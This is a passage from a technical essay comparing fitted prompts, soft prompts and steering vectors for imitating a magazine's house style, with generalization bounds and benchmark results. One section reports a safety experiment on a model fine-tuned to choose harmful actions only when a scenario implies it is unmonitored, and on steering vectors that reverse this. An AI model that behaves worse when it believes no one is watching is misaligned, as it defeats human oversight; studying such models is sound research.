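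Testing the prompt on articles kept out of the fitting will show whether it relies on a stock phrase, because few of those articles contain the phrase, but not whether it relies on a subject that all the articles share. If all the articles are about sailing, a prompt that amounts to "write about boats" will pass this test and then fail on an article about taxes.

### A bound on the gap

Statistical theory can limit how much worse a prompt does on new examples, provided that they come from the same source as the old ones. For one prompt chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality states that the average loss on $n$ random examples is too low by more than $t$ with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. But a search compares many prompts, and some will look good by luck. To get a limit that holds for all of them at once, we divide a total failure probability $\delta$ among the prompts, giving prompt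 $p$ the share $\delta P(p)$, where $P$ is a probability distribution over prompts. Setting $e^{-2nt^2} = \delta P(p)$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(p)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The gap is the expected loss on new examples minus the average loss on the $n$ examples used for fitting.

The formula requires a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of drafts that a judge rejects. Log loss doesn't qualify, because it has no upper limit. The editor also has to fix the prior $P$ before seeing the data. Otherwise they could assign a probability of 1 to whatever prompt the search returned, and the bound would not account for the search.

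Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, the vocabulary has 50,000, and $\delta = 0.05$. If the prior treats all token strings as equally likely, $\ln(1/P(p))$ is $20 \ln 50{,}000$, or about 216. A language model can supply a better prior, as it does in BayesPrompt. If it encodes the prompt at an average of 3 bits per token, the total is 60 bits, and $\ln(1/P(p))$ is about 42.

| Examples | Bound with uniform prior | Bound with text prior |
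|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 1.48 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

A bound above 1 guarantees nothing, since two losses between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. Even with the text prior, the bound is of little use to the editor. If a judge rejected 10% of the drafts for the 50 articles, the bound would guarantee only that the judge rejects no more than 77% of new drafts.

The text prior gives a tighter bound than the uniform prior only for prompts that read like text. The gibberish prompts that Shi and colleagues found have a typical perplexity of about 900,000. The uniform prior in effect gives every prompt a perplexity of 50,000, so the text prior would give these prompts a looser bound.

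The bound is even looser for learned vectors. A steering vector or soft token with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, so a uniform prior gives a bound of about 4.8 even with 1,000 examples. Counting the possibilities therefore can't rule out overfitting, though it doesn't show that such vectors overfit.

### Making the bound informative

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, calculated bounds of this kind for prompts that asked Gemini 2.0 Flash whether online comments were hate speech. They used 150 to 300 labeled comments and a variant of the formula that is tighter when the training error is low.

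Two changes made the bounds informative. First, the language model used to compute a prompt's probability was given a statement that the prompt was for detecting hate speech. This made the handwritten question "Does this input contain hate speech?" about 300,000 times more probable. The prior remained valid because the statement was written without using the labeled comments. Second, the search minimized the bound, which penalizes improbable prompts, instead of the training error. The bounds below are adjusted to the same number of examples.

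| Prompt | Prior | Training error | Test error | Bound on error |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten | Empty | 20.0% | 14.5% | 82% |
| Searched for accuracy | Informed | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95% |
| Searched for the bound | Empty | 13.3% | 14.9% | 73% |
| Searched for the bound | Informed | 13.1% | 11.2% | 47% |

The search that optimized for accuracy returned a long question listing race, religion and other characteristics. This prompt had the lowest training error, but its error was more than 50% higher on the test set. The search with the informed prior returned "Is this hate speech?", which had a lower error on the test set than in training. This suggests that penalizing improbable prompts reduces overfitting, but the evidence is weak because the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap and the experiment used only one dataset.

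A guarantee of at most 47% errors is also barely better than tossing a coin. The best bound depended on a short, probable prompt that names the target. The editor can't name the house style, so a prompt that produces it may have to be long or unusual, which would loosen the bound.

### Gains that shrink on new examples

In practice, prompts generalize much better than the bounds guarantee. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* applied GEPA to the instructions of an agent that writes reports with citations. GEPA used 24 questions for feedback and 24 to select prompts. The best prompt raised the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.202 on the selection questions. On 500 questions about topics that appeared in neither set, it raised the score by only 0.079, from 0.702 to 0.781.

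The winning instructions were about 3,600 words long, and nearly half was a list of training questions with their answers. The list seems to have been useless, since the prompt gained about as much on the listed questions as on new topics. The inflated gain more likely arose because GEPA picked the best of seven candidates using noisy scores on just 24 questions. A 3,600-word prompt fitted to 24 examples has a bound above 12, yet this one improved the agent's answers on new topics.

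Other small selection sets have given misleading results. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their accuracy differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out examples. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) compared the validation and test results of 17 optimized prompts. They gained an average of 7.9 points in validation and 5.2 on the test, and three of the 12 that improved in validation got worse on the test.

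Optimizing a prompt can also make it worse. In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) used his own version of GEPA to fit prompts for GPT-4o mini to 30 math problems. The model solved 34.0% of the test problems on average with the fitted prompts, compared with 62.4% with the starting prompt. Singh attributes the drop to overfitting. However, the model solved only about 33% of the training problems with the starting prompt, so the training and test sets may differ in difficulty or scoring, and overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

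### Edits that help one task and hurt another

A prompt can also fail because the new task is different. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* looks for the kinds of edits that cause this. Its main analysis compares 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from one optimizer, MIPROv2, and records how each revision changed accuracy. GPT-4o rated the prompts on 12 features, such as redundant information, and a program searched the inserted text for certain phrases. The researchers then compared revisions that added a feature with those that didn't, weighting the data so that both groups started from similar prompts.

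Four associations remained significant after correction for the large number of comparisons.

| Edit | Task | Difference in accuracy change |
|---|---|---:|
| Adding reminders such as "make sure to" | Math | −10.3 points |
| Asking for brevity or simplicity | Logic | −8.3 points |
| Adding redundant information | Joining the last letters of words | −6.0 points |
| Asking the model to monitor its reasoning | Joining the last letters of words | +6.2 points |

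These are correlations, so the edits may not have caused the changes. For example, an optimizer may add reminders mainly when a prompt is already doing badly. The result for reminders also comes mostly from one of the two math datasets, where the unweighted difference was −27.7 points, compared with −1.9 in the other. When the researchers used the correlations to predict where optimization would succeed on a new type of task, their predictions were worse than chance.

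None of the tasks involved prose style, but the results give the editor reason to test each kind of article separately. A request for brevity might improve the magazine's news items and spoil its essays, and if 40 of the 50 examples are news items, the average score would not show the harm to the essays.

A prompt optimized for one model can also make other models worse. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested the best prompt found for each of seven models on other models. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model, but it made five of the seven other models worse at chess puzzles. Another model's prompt improved all seven others.

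### Variation between fits

Two runs of a search can return prompts of different quality even with the same examples and model, because the search makes random choices. A random seed determines these choices, so researchers measure the variation by repeating the search with several seeds.

Singh's GEPA prompts had a standard deviation of 7.0 points over five seeds. In another version of the search, letting the proposer write five candidates per round instead of three raised average accuracy from 39.3% to 55.6%, but it also raised the standard deviation from 4.7 to 17.5 points. The 17.5 figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only three seeds. *ESPO* (2026) reports much steadier results with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over three seeds and seven benchmarks, the average standard deviation was 1.2 points for its own method and 1.8 for GEPA. Readable search therefore isn't always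 unstable, but these experiments differ in too many ways to show that the stronger model was the reason for the steadier results.

*p1* (2026) finds that optimization works best when candidate prompts get clearly different scores, and that averaging over many varied examples can hide these differences. Its method keeps a small set of examples on which the candidates differ most, which led to better prompts for reasoning tasks. The editor could select prompts using the articles that best separate good guides from bad ones, but would need to test the final prompt on other articles, because the selected articles are not a random sample.

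The results of soft prompts vary with the seed and the starting values. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained a model to find objects in images from 10-shot datasets. Across three seeds, results varied an average of 7.9 times as much with soft prompts, which trained a few thousand parameters, as with LoRA, which trained 174.6 million. The paper suggests that training ends in different local optima more often when there are so few parameters. If so, a method that trains fewer parameters may have less room to memorize the examples but be harder to train reliably.

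*Concentrate Attention* (2024) compared five ways to set a soft prompt's starting values and tested the resulting prompts on movie reviews, a domain not used in training. Accuracy ranged from 62.0% with random vocabulary words to 67.3% with words from the task's data. No starting point is best for every model. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) trained soft prompts to make models rate texts as particular people would. Starting from text generally worked better for Llama models, while random values worked slightly better for Qwen 3.5 9B. The Qwen model's scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.015 across three seeds, compared with up to 0.09 for Llama 3.2 1B.

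### Steering vectors from one example

A steering vector trained on one text can store only that text, as the vectors of Subramani and colleagues did, or it can learn something more general. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors trained to make a chosen answer more or less probable for a single input.

One experiment used a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to choose harmful actions in fictional scenarios, but only when the scenario implied that nobody was monitoring it. Each steering vector was trained on one scenario in which the model behaved well. The best vector reversed 93.4% of the model's benign choices when added, and 83.4% of its harmful choices when subtracted.

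These figures are for the vector that did best on the test set, so they are somewhat optimistic. Results varied with the training example, although the median vector among the strongest ones also worked well. In a second experiment, on refusals, results varied widely. The fine-tuning may also have given the model a single switch between good and bad behavior, which would be easier to find from one example than a house style with many separate habits.

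The post suggests trying each vector on a few validation examples before relying on it. The editor could train ten vectors, each on a different article, and keep the one that works best on other articles, but should then test it on articles that weren't used to choose it.

### Steering vectors from ten pairs

Difference-in-means vectors are averages, so they become more stable as the number of pairs grows. Suppose that the difference between the two texts in each pair is a common vector plus independent noise, and that the noise is typically $r$ times as long as the common vector. With many dimensions, the average over $n$ pairs then has a cosine similarity with the common vector of about

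$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2/n}}.$$

Ten pairs give a similarity of 0.95 if $r = 1$, but only 0.73 if $r = 3$. With $r = 3$, it takes about 100 pairs to reach 0.96.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how many example pairs are needed to compute a stable steering vector for Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each of 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behavior and personality, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from smaller random samples. In the usual format, where each pair gives the same question with opposite answers, most vectors needed about 150 pairs to reach a similarity of 0.95 with the reference. Ten pairs were enough for most sets when he instead put opposite instructions before the question and recorded activations before the model answered.

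Much of this agreement probably comes from the instructions, which were the same for every question in a set and so shifted the activations in a similar way each time. The editor has no instruction that describes the house style, so their vectors may converge more slowly.

Close agreement also doesn't show that a vector represents the intended behavior. Averaging removes noise that differs between pairs, but keeps everything the pairs have in common. If the magazine's articles are always longer than the neutral versions, length is part of the common vector, and adding pairs only makes the estimate of that vector more precise. In Braun's experiments, vectors for the same behavior from seven prompt formats had similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. If a behavior has only one direction, two nearly perpendicular vectors can't both point exactly along it.

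The seven formats worked about equally well on average, but none was reliable. Depending on the format, steering made the desired answer less probable for 29% to 43% of the test questions. For the hardest behaviors, the rate was around half. Close agreement between the individual pairs and their average was a more useful sign than stability, since behaviors with closer agreement were easier to steer. The editor can calculate this agreement before writing any drafts, though pairs that all differ in length would also agree closely.

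### Checks for 50 articles

The most important check is to hold out whole topics. The editor could sort the articles by subject and divide them into three groups, with no subject in more than one group. The editor would fit candidate prompts to 30 articles, use another 10 to choose among them, and test the chosen prompt once on the last 10. If all 50 articles are about sailing, someone will have to find or write a few on other subjects.

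A test like this works equally well for readable prompts, soft prompts and steering vectors. The control is fixed before the test, so its length doesn't matter and the $\ln(1/P(p))$ term drops out of the bound. With $\delta = 0.05$, testing one control on 25 new articles gives a bound of 0.24, much better than the 0.67 for a fluent prompt fitted to 50 articles. Testing ten controls on the same 25 articles and keeping the best raises the bound to 0.33. The bound still assumes that the test articles are a random sample of those the editor will want written.

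But a single split can be misleading. *SPEAR* (2026) divided 130 examples into two equal halves. On one task, the agreement score of its own prompt was 0.44 lower on the test half than on the development half, while GEPA's was 0.21 higher. The editor can avoid depending on one split by repeating the whole procedure five times, holding out different topics each time, so that every article is used for testing once.

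Repeated fits show how much of a result is luck. For each method, the editor should run fits with several seeds and several subsets of the articles, then report the average and the spread. If two methods differ by three points and each varies by seven from run to run, a few runs can't show which is better. Steering vectors should be checked the same way. The editor can compute one from each half of the articles to see whether the direction is stable, then test both on new articles to see whether they work.

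A contrast set shows which feature the control has learned. For each test article, the editor needs a version with the same content and length but without the house style. A control that has learned the style should raise the probability of the magazine's version but not of the other version. The numbers below are invented changes in log probability.

| Control | Magazine's version | Neutral version | Difference |
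|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | +60 | +55 | +5 |
| B | +40 | −10 | +50 |

A does better on the magazine's articles, but it helps the neutral versions almost as much, so it probably captures the subject or the length. If the editor built a steering vector from a model's neutral drafts, the contrast set should come from another writer. Otherwise, a vector that only makes the text sound less like that model would pass the test.

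The drafts also need checking. The editor can look for boats in articles about taxes, for drafts that always stop near 400 tokens, and for wording copied from the examples. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* reports a similar check that searched 19 prompts for eight-word sequences from the benchmark and found none in 16 of them, though this method misses paraphrases. If a readable prompt contains a suspicious passage, the editor can delete it and score the prompt again. A soft prompt or steering vector has no passage to delete, so the editor has to rely on the drafts and the contrast set.

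## How fitted prompts and steering score against each other

The editor can test a fitted prompt against a steering vector by giving both the same held-out outlines and seeing which produces better articles. Researchers have published several comparisons of prompting and steering, but most used prompts written from a description of the target. Their scores mainly show how steering compares with a good instruction, which the editor doesn't have.

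### AxBench

Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, on two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the steering methods could use 72 responses from GPT-4o mini that contained the concept and 72 ordinary responses from Gemma. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt from the concept's description, without seeing any examples, and the researchers put this prompt before each test question.

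A judge model rated every response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it answered the question ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. Any rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, so a method can't make up for irrelevant answers by overdoing the concept.

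Prompting averaged 0.894, and fine-tuning with LoRA adapters averaged 0.615. The best steering vectors averaged 0.543. They came from ReFT-r1, which trains one vector both to detect a concept and to produce it. Difference-in-means vectors averaged 0.239.

Prompting scored higher than steering even though steering got more tuning. The prompt had no setting to adjust, but for each concept and steering method, Wu and colleagues tried 14 coefficients on five questions, kept the one that scored best, and tested it on five others.

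The contrast texts, however, probably hurt the difference-in-means vectors. The two sets of texts came from different models and answered different questions, so the difference between their averages also includes differences in writing habits and subject matter.

A vector can evidently be good for recognizing a concept even when it is poor for producing it. When Wu and colleagues used the vectors to detect concepts, a difference-in-means vector ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time, slightly more often than a judge model that had read the concept's description.

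### Later methods on the same benchmark

Several later methods scored much closer to prompting, and some scored higher than it. The table gives scores for Gemma-2-9B with steering at layer 20, except for the last two methods, which steer at every layer. The results come from Wu and colleagues, Bao and colleagues, and Heyman and Vandeputte.

| Method | Information about each concept | Score |
|---|---|---:|
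| Prompt | Description | 1.075 |
| Trained vector, coefficient fixed at 1 | 72 examples | 0.024 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 72 examples, 72 contrast texts | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 72 examples, 72 contrast texts | 0.630 |
| Trained vector and coefficient | 72 examples | 0.821 |
| The same, on four prompt tokens only | 72 examples | 0.859 |
| The same, with a preference loss | 72 examples, each with a neutral version | 0.905 |
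| Token-specific steering, trained on likelihood | 72 examples | 0.827 |
| Token-specific steering, trained on activations | 72 examples, prompts that ask for the concept | 1.120 |

Only the last method beat the prompt on this model. It is trained to imitate a prompt's activations, so it is the only steering method in the table that had access to the description. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained the same kind of steering only to make the example responses more probable, the score fell to 0.827. On Gemma-2-2B, the version trained on activations scored 0.871, compared with 0.731 for the prompt, but its answers were noticeably less relevant.

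The results of Bao and colleagues are more encouraging for the editor, because they trained their vectors on examples alone. They added each vector only to a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt, and trained it with a preference loss that compared each example with a neutral answer to the same question. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.803 with the vectors and 0.698 with prompting. Qwen2.5-32B, which they tested on 100 concepts, scored 1.102 with the vectors and 1.060 with prompting. So on two of three models, a vector fitted to examples did better than a prompt written from a description.

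The leads are modest, though, and GPT-4o mini both wrote the example responses and judged the results. A vector that makes a model write a little more like GPT-4o mini could score higher as a result. Many of the benchmark's concepts also concern particular words or subjects, because they came from automatic descriptions of features inside Gemma. A vector that can make a model mention a bridge may not be able to make it structure paragraphs the way a magazine does.

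### Comparing at the same coherence

A comparison can favor steering simply because the researchers used a large coefficient and accepted less coherent text. Heyman and Vandeputte controlled for this in a test of three traits: flattery, evil and a tendency to invent facts. A judge rated how coherent the prompted responses were. The researchers then adjusted each steering method's coefficient until its responses were as coherent as the prompted ones, and compared how strongly both sets showed the trait, on a scale from 0 to 100.

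| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference-in-means vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Token-specific steering, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific steering, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Steering at every layer matched or beat prompting in most cases, while the standard difference-in-means vector scored far lower. But when Heyman and Vandeputte accepted a coherence of 80 out of 100, that vector's score on Qwen rose from 34.8 to 74.8. Without the control for coherence, the vector would have appeared to beat the prompt.

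All the steering methods in this test learned from responses the model wrote when instructed to show the trait. The last three also learned from the activations those instructions produced. The results therefore show how well steering can reproduce the effect of a prompt that already works.

In a test with 12 types of formatting instruction, steering alone worked less well than prompting. Four models followed 61% to 72% of instructions with token-specific steering at every layer, trained on likelihood, and 62% to 86% with prompting. Some instructions specify a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single vector per type of instruction can't represent that number. Combining the prompt with token-specific steering at one layer worked best of these. The models then followed 83% to 93% of instructions, but coherence fell by up to six points.

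### Steering for only a few tokens

Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to the target. Bao and colleagues measured this by having steered models solve math word problems. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-32B solved, averaged over 50 concepts.

| Control | Problems solved |
|---|---:|
| None | 97% |
| Prompt | 93% |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 79% |
| Vector on every token | 7% |

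Steering only four tokens avoids most of the damage but still causes more than a prompt does. An editor who wants correct figures in an article about taxes should test for that damage separately, because a style score won't show it.

With inputs of about 1,000 tokens, the four-token vectors were also less successful than prompts at getting the concept into the output. Their overall score was 1.08 on Qwen2.5-32B and 0.58 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.47 and 1.33 for prompting. But when the input told the model to avoid the concept, prompts were the easiest control to override, and vectors applied to every token were the hardest.

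In October 2026, Zhu and Zhu reported that brief steering can work without special training. They applied existing difference-in-means vectors only to the last prompt token, or to five tokens starting there, in four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. This often kept most of the control that steering at every token gave, and it lowered accuracy on general knowledge or math questions less.

Whether steering or prompting did better depended on the task. Prompts worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a math problem in a box. Steering worked better for refusing harmful requests and for giving the final answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to override that tendency. If the magazine never uses the headings and bullet points that an assistant model tends to add, steering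 may suppress them more reliably than an instruction in a style guide.

In the formatting tasks, the effect also lasted after steering stopped. The model wrote out its reasoning and still gave its final answer in the intended format. Steering one token might therefore affect the end of an article, though Zhu and Zhu didn't test long prose.

### Learned tokens, instructions and adapters

The comparisons above are between steering and written prompts. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, also tested learned input vectors. They trained one new token for each of 15 behaviors that a program can check: answering in one of five languages, staying within a length range, using a certain capitalization style, or writing a certain number of sentences.

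Each token learned from a written instruction. The frozen model processed the same answer twice, once after the question $x$ and the instruction $I_b$, and once after the question and the new token $b$. Training changed the token's embedding to reduce the divergence between the two sets of predictions:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y \mid x, I_b)\,\|\,P(y \mid x, b)\big).$$

The researchers used 50,000 questions per behavior, with answers from a larger model, and varied the instruction among ten phrasings. They initialized the embedding as the average of the instruction's word embeddings.

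For single behaviors, the tokens did about as well as the instructions. On Qwen3-8B, 92.0% of answers met the requirement with a token and 91.7% with an instruction. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 91.1% and 90.4%. Successful copying should produce this result, so the editor can't tell from it whether a token could learn a style for which there is no instruction.

The study was mainly about combining behaviors. Radevski and colleagues trained one more token to mean "and", using pairs of 11 behaviors while keeping the tokens for the behaviors fixed. They kept four behaviors out of this stage: German, title case, answers of 70 to 90 words, and answers of three sentences. A program then checked whether each answer met all the requirements at once. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

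| Method | Two behaviors used in training "and" | Two, at least one held out | Three, at least one held out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Difference-in-means vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| LM-Steer | 18.1% | 13.4% | 2.1% |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5% | 44.8% | 17.6% |
| Instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Tokens without "and" | 81.3% | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Tokens with trained "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% | 59.5% |
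| Tokens with trained "and", plus instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 62.9% |

The adapters and LM-Steer, which applies a trained transformation just before the model predicts a token, had the same training data, objective and schedule as the fitted tokens. This makes the comparison unusually well matched, but the adapters were still at a disadvantage because they were trained separately and merged afterward, while the "and" token was trained on pairs. LM-Steer was designed for loose preferences such as positive sentiment, so it is poorly suited to exact requirements.

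The result for difference-in-means vectors is weak evidence about steering in general. The researchers built these vectors with another group's code instead of the shared training procedure, and the outputs had an average quality of only 1.1 out of 5, which suggests that the setup was unsuitable. A fixed direction also seems a poor way to make a model stop after 70 to 90 words.

The tokens' advantage over instructions depended on the model. When asked for three behaviors at once, at least one of them held out, Qwen3-14B met all three requirements 68.0% of the time with tokens and 61.4% with instructions. But tokens did slightly worse than instructions on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model (39.5% against 40.2%), and also on OLMo-7B and Gemma3-4B. When Radevski and colleagues added a fourth requirement, to put the answer in the JSON data format, Qwen3-14B met all four 53.5% of the time with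 tokens, 64.4% with instructions and 67.5% with both.

Using a trained token with written instructions also beat instructions alone on combinations with held-out behaviors in all seven models tested. The editor could do the same by training a token on the articles and writing instructions for whatever is easy to state, such as length.

### Which styles steer well

Most of a house style is unlike the concepts and formatting rules in these tests. Subbiah and colleagues studied 36 writing traits that are closer to house style, taken from the PLUME benchmark of Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues. For each trait, they built difference-in-means vectors for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B from responses to instructions to show the trait or avoid it.

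Six traits were among the ten for which steering was most effective in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capital letters for emphasis. Another six were among the ten least effective in both: tweet style, screenplay style, rhyme, third-person narration, question-and-answer structure and conditional sentences. Emojis worked well only in Qwen, and words like "buzz" and "splash" only in Llama. According to Subbiah and colleagues, steering works best for traits that the models often show anyway and that affect a whole text. Rhyme, by contrast, matters mostly at the ends of lines, but the steering vector has the same strength at every token.

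The most distinctive parts of a house style may be the hardest to steer toward if they are unusual for the model or appear only in certain places. Exemplars may work better for these parts, as they did for tweet style in tests by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues.

Subbiah and colleagues tuned the vectors on short general questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, and then used the same vectors to write summaries and emails. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries, and second-person narration and headers transferred poorly in both models. Tweet style became stronger. The second test used a different judge and rating scale, so some of the change may come from the scoring. Even so, a coefficient that works for the magazine's news items may need adjusting for its essays.

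Vectors also interfered with each other. When two were applied at once, average trait scores fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combining them. With four, most combinations no longer showed the traits on average. This would be a problem for an editor who built separate vectors for tone, openings and sentence length. A single vector fitted to whole articles avoids combining vectors, but it may not capture all three features.

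The study didn't test prompts, so it can't show whether they would have handled the difficult traits better. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared prompting with steering on Llama-3.1-8B, using 50 behaviors. They built each steering vector from 200 examples, and the prompt told the model who or what to be. A judge rated from 0 to 100 how well responses showed the behavior.

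| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify general tendencies but works poorly for behaviors that require specific knowledge. A house style involves both. The prompts for public figures worked because the model had been trained on text about them, an advantage it wouldn't have with a small magazine.

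Steering's slight lead for personality traits is also less impressive given the quality of its responses. Averaged over all behaviors, steered responses scored 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, compared with about 88 and at least 79 for prompted ones. At equal coherence, steering might well have scored below prompting in every row.

### Control and accuracy in summaries

An article written from an outline has to contain the right facts as well as the right style, much like a summary. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, using 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They computed each difference-in-means vector from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in one property. The prompting arm had an added instruction, such as to use simple language. These are the averages for Llama 1B on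 news articles:

| Property | Neutral prompt | Prompt with instruction | Vector, strength 1 | Vector, strength 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Focus on a topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty (lower is simpler) | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |

At strength 1, steering did about as well as the instruction. At strength 2, it affected topic and sentiment much more but made the text less simple than at strength 1. In larger models, the two methods were about equal.

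The instructions barely affected the quality of the summaries, while strong steering damaged it. Models first invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that weren't in the source, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the target. Steering for sentiment caused more invented facts than steering for readability. These inventions would raise a score that measures only sentiment, so any comparison for the magazine also has to check articles against their outlines.

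Steering could be weaker when combined with an instruction. In Gemma 12B, a steering strength of 0.5 with an instruction moved sentiment as far as a strength of about 1.5 without one. Large strengths still damaged the text, but Braun and colleagues found that the combination gave the best balance of control and quality.

### Why these scores do not settle the question

The comparisons share a more basic problem than differences in scoring. The table shows what each method was given.

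| Study | Steering or learned vector | Prompt | How the researchers set the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 144 examples | Written from a description | Best of 14 coefficients for each concept |
| Bao and colleagues | 72 examples, some with neutral versions | Written from a description | Trained, after tuning on three concepts |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, traits | Up to 1,000 responses to instructions | Instruction | Adjusted to match the prompt's coherence |
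| Radevski and colleagues | 50,000 questions and an instruction, for tokens | Instruction | Token embedding trained, no separate coefficient |
| Bas and Novak | 200 examples | Description of the persona | Coefficients from 1 to 20 |
| Braun and colleagues | 100 contrasting pairs | Instruction | Several fixed strengths |

None of these prompts was fitted to the examples that the vectors learned from. The prompts started from the description that a search for a readable prompt would have to find. When steering wins anyway, as in the study by Bao and colleagues, the result is strong evidence for steering, which had no description to work from. But prompting beat most steering methods on *AxBench*, and that kind of result doesn't show that an editor with 50 articles could find an equally good prompt.

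Giving the examples to the prompting arm wouldn't fix this, because a language model would immediately guess the concept from 72 responses that mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Hewitt and colleagues' "likely" experiment used a target that was harder to guess, but it didn't include a steering vector.

### A fair test

A fair test needs a target that people recognize but haven't described. Human-written articles from a magazine are suitable, as long as the model doesn't know the magazine by name. Every method should get the same 50 articles and outlines, plus the same neutral articles written by the frozen model, which can serve as contrast texts, rejected answers or examples to avoid. Nobody may supply a description of the target, but a method that searches for readable prompts may generate one from the articles.

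The test should include several kinds of fitted prompt: exemplars alone, a searched style guide, a token-search prompt and a soft prompt. It should also include a difference-in-means steering vector, a vector trained on every token and one trained on a few prompt tokens. Token-specific steering could be included if it imitates the activations that exemplars produce rather than those an instruction produces.

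Each method also needs the same amount of tuning. Wu and colleagues chose among 14 coefficients using five questions, which meant scoring 70 responses for every concept. If a steering vector gets 70 scored drafts, the search for a style guide and the choice of exemplars should each get 70 too. Researchers can tune general settings, such as learning rates, on other magazines beforehand if they do so for every method. They should report training time separately, because a gradient step and a scored draft take different amounts of compute.

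The final test should use subjects that weren't used for fitting or tuning. Magazine staff could judge whether each draft reads like the magazine without knowing its source, and a classifier trained on other articles could provide a second measure. Someone would also have to check each draft for copied sentences and facts that aren't in the outline.

Lastly, the comparison should be at equal coherence. Suppose that a fitted prompt gets 40% of its drafts accepted by the staff, with a coherence of 90. A steering vector gets 30% accepted at a coherence of 94 with one coefficient, and 48% at a coherence of 84 with a larger one. Interpolating between the two gives

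$$30 + \frac{94 - 90}{94 - 84}\,(48 - 30) = 37.2,$$

so at a coherence of 90 the prompt is slightly ahead, although the vector has the highest acceptance rate. The coherence judge would need to see some real articles first, since it might otherwise mark down a house style that uses fragments or sudden changes of subject.

One magazine wouldn't be enough to compare the methods. With 50 test articles per method and acceptance rates of 40% and 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, as large as the difference itself. With 20 magazines and 1,000 articles per method, it would be about 2 points. The true uncertainty would be larger, because articles for the same magazine tend to be accepted or rejected together.

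Radevski and colleagues' study comes closest to this test among those discussed here. It compares a learned input vector with instructions, steering and adapters, and three of its methods share the same data and training procedure. It falls short mainly because every target began as an instruction and its tokens were trained on 50,000 questions. Heyman and Vandeputte's trait experiment comes closer to meeting the requirement of equal coherence. Popp and colleagues' author-style experiments have the most suitable target, since they used real scientists' abstracts and nobody described the styles. A researcher could fit prompts and steering vectors to the same set of those abstracts and compare them using Heyman and Vandeputte's procedure.

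## Whether an unreadable prompt can be explained

Suppose the editor has trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors on the 50 articles. It works, and colleagues want to know what it makes the model do. The obvious approach is to replace each vector with the nearest token in the embedding table and read the result.

### Reading the nearest tokens

Lester and colleagues looked up the tokens nearest to the vectors in trained soft prompts and found words loosely related to the task. For a prompt trained on yes/no questions, about a fifth of which were about nature or science, the nearest tokens often included "science", "technology" and "engineering". But the words didn't form an instruction. When a vector had started as the embedding of a possible answer, that answer was often still among the nearest tokens after training. Lester and colleagues think training stores the possible answers in the prompt,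 though the vector may just have moved little from where it started.

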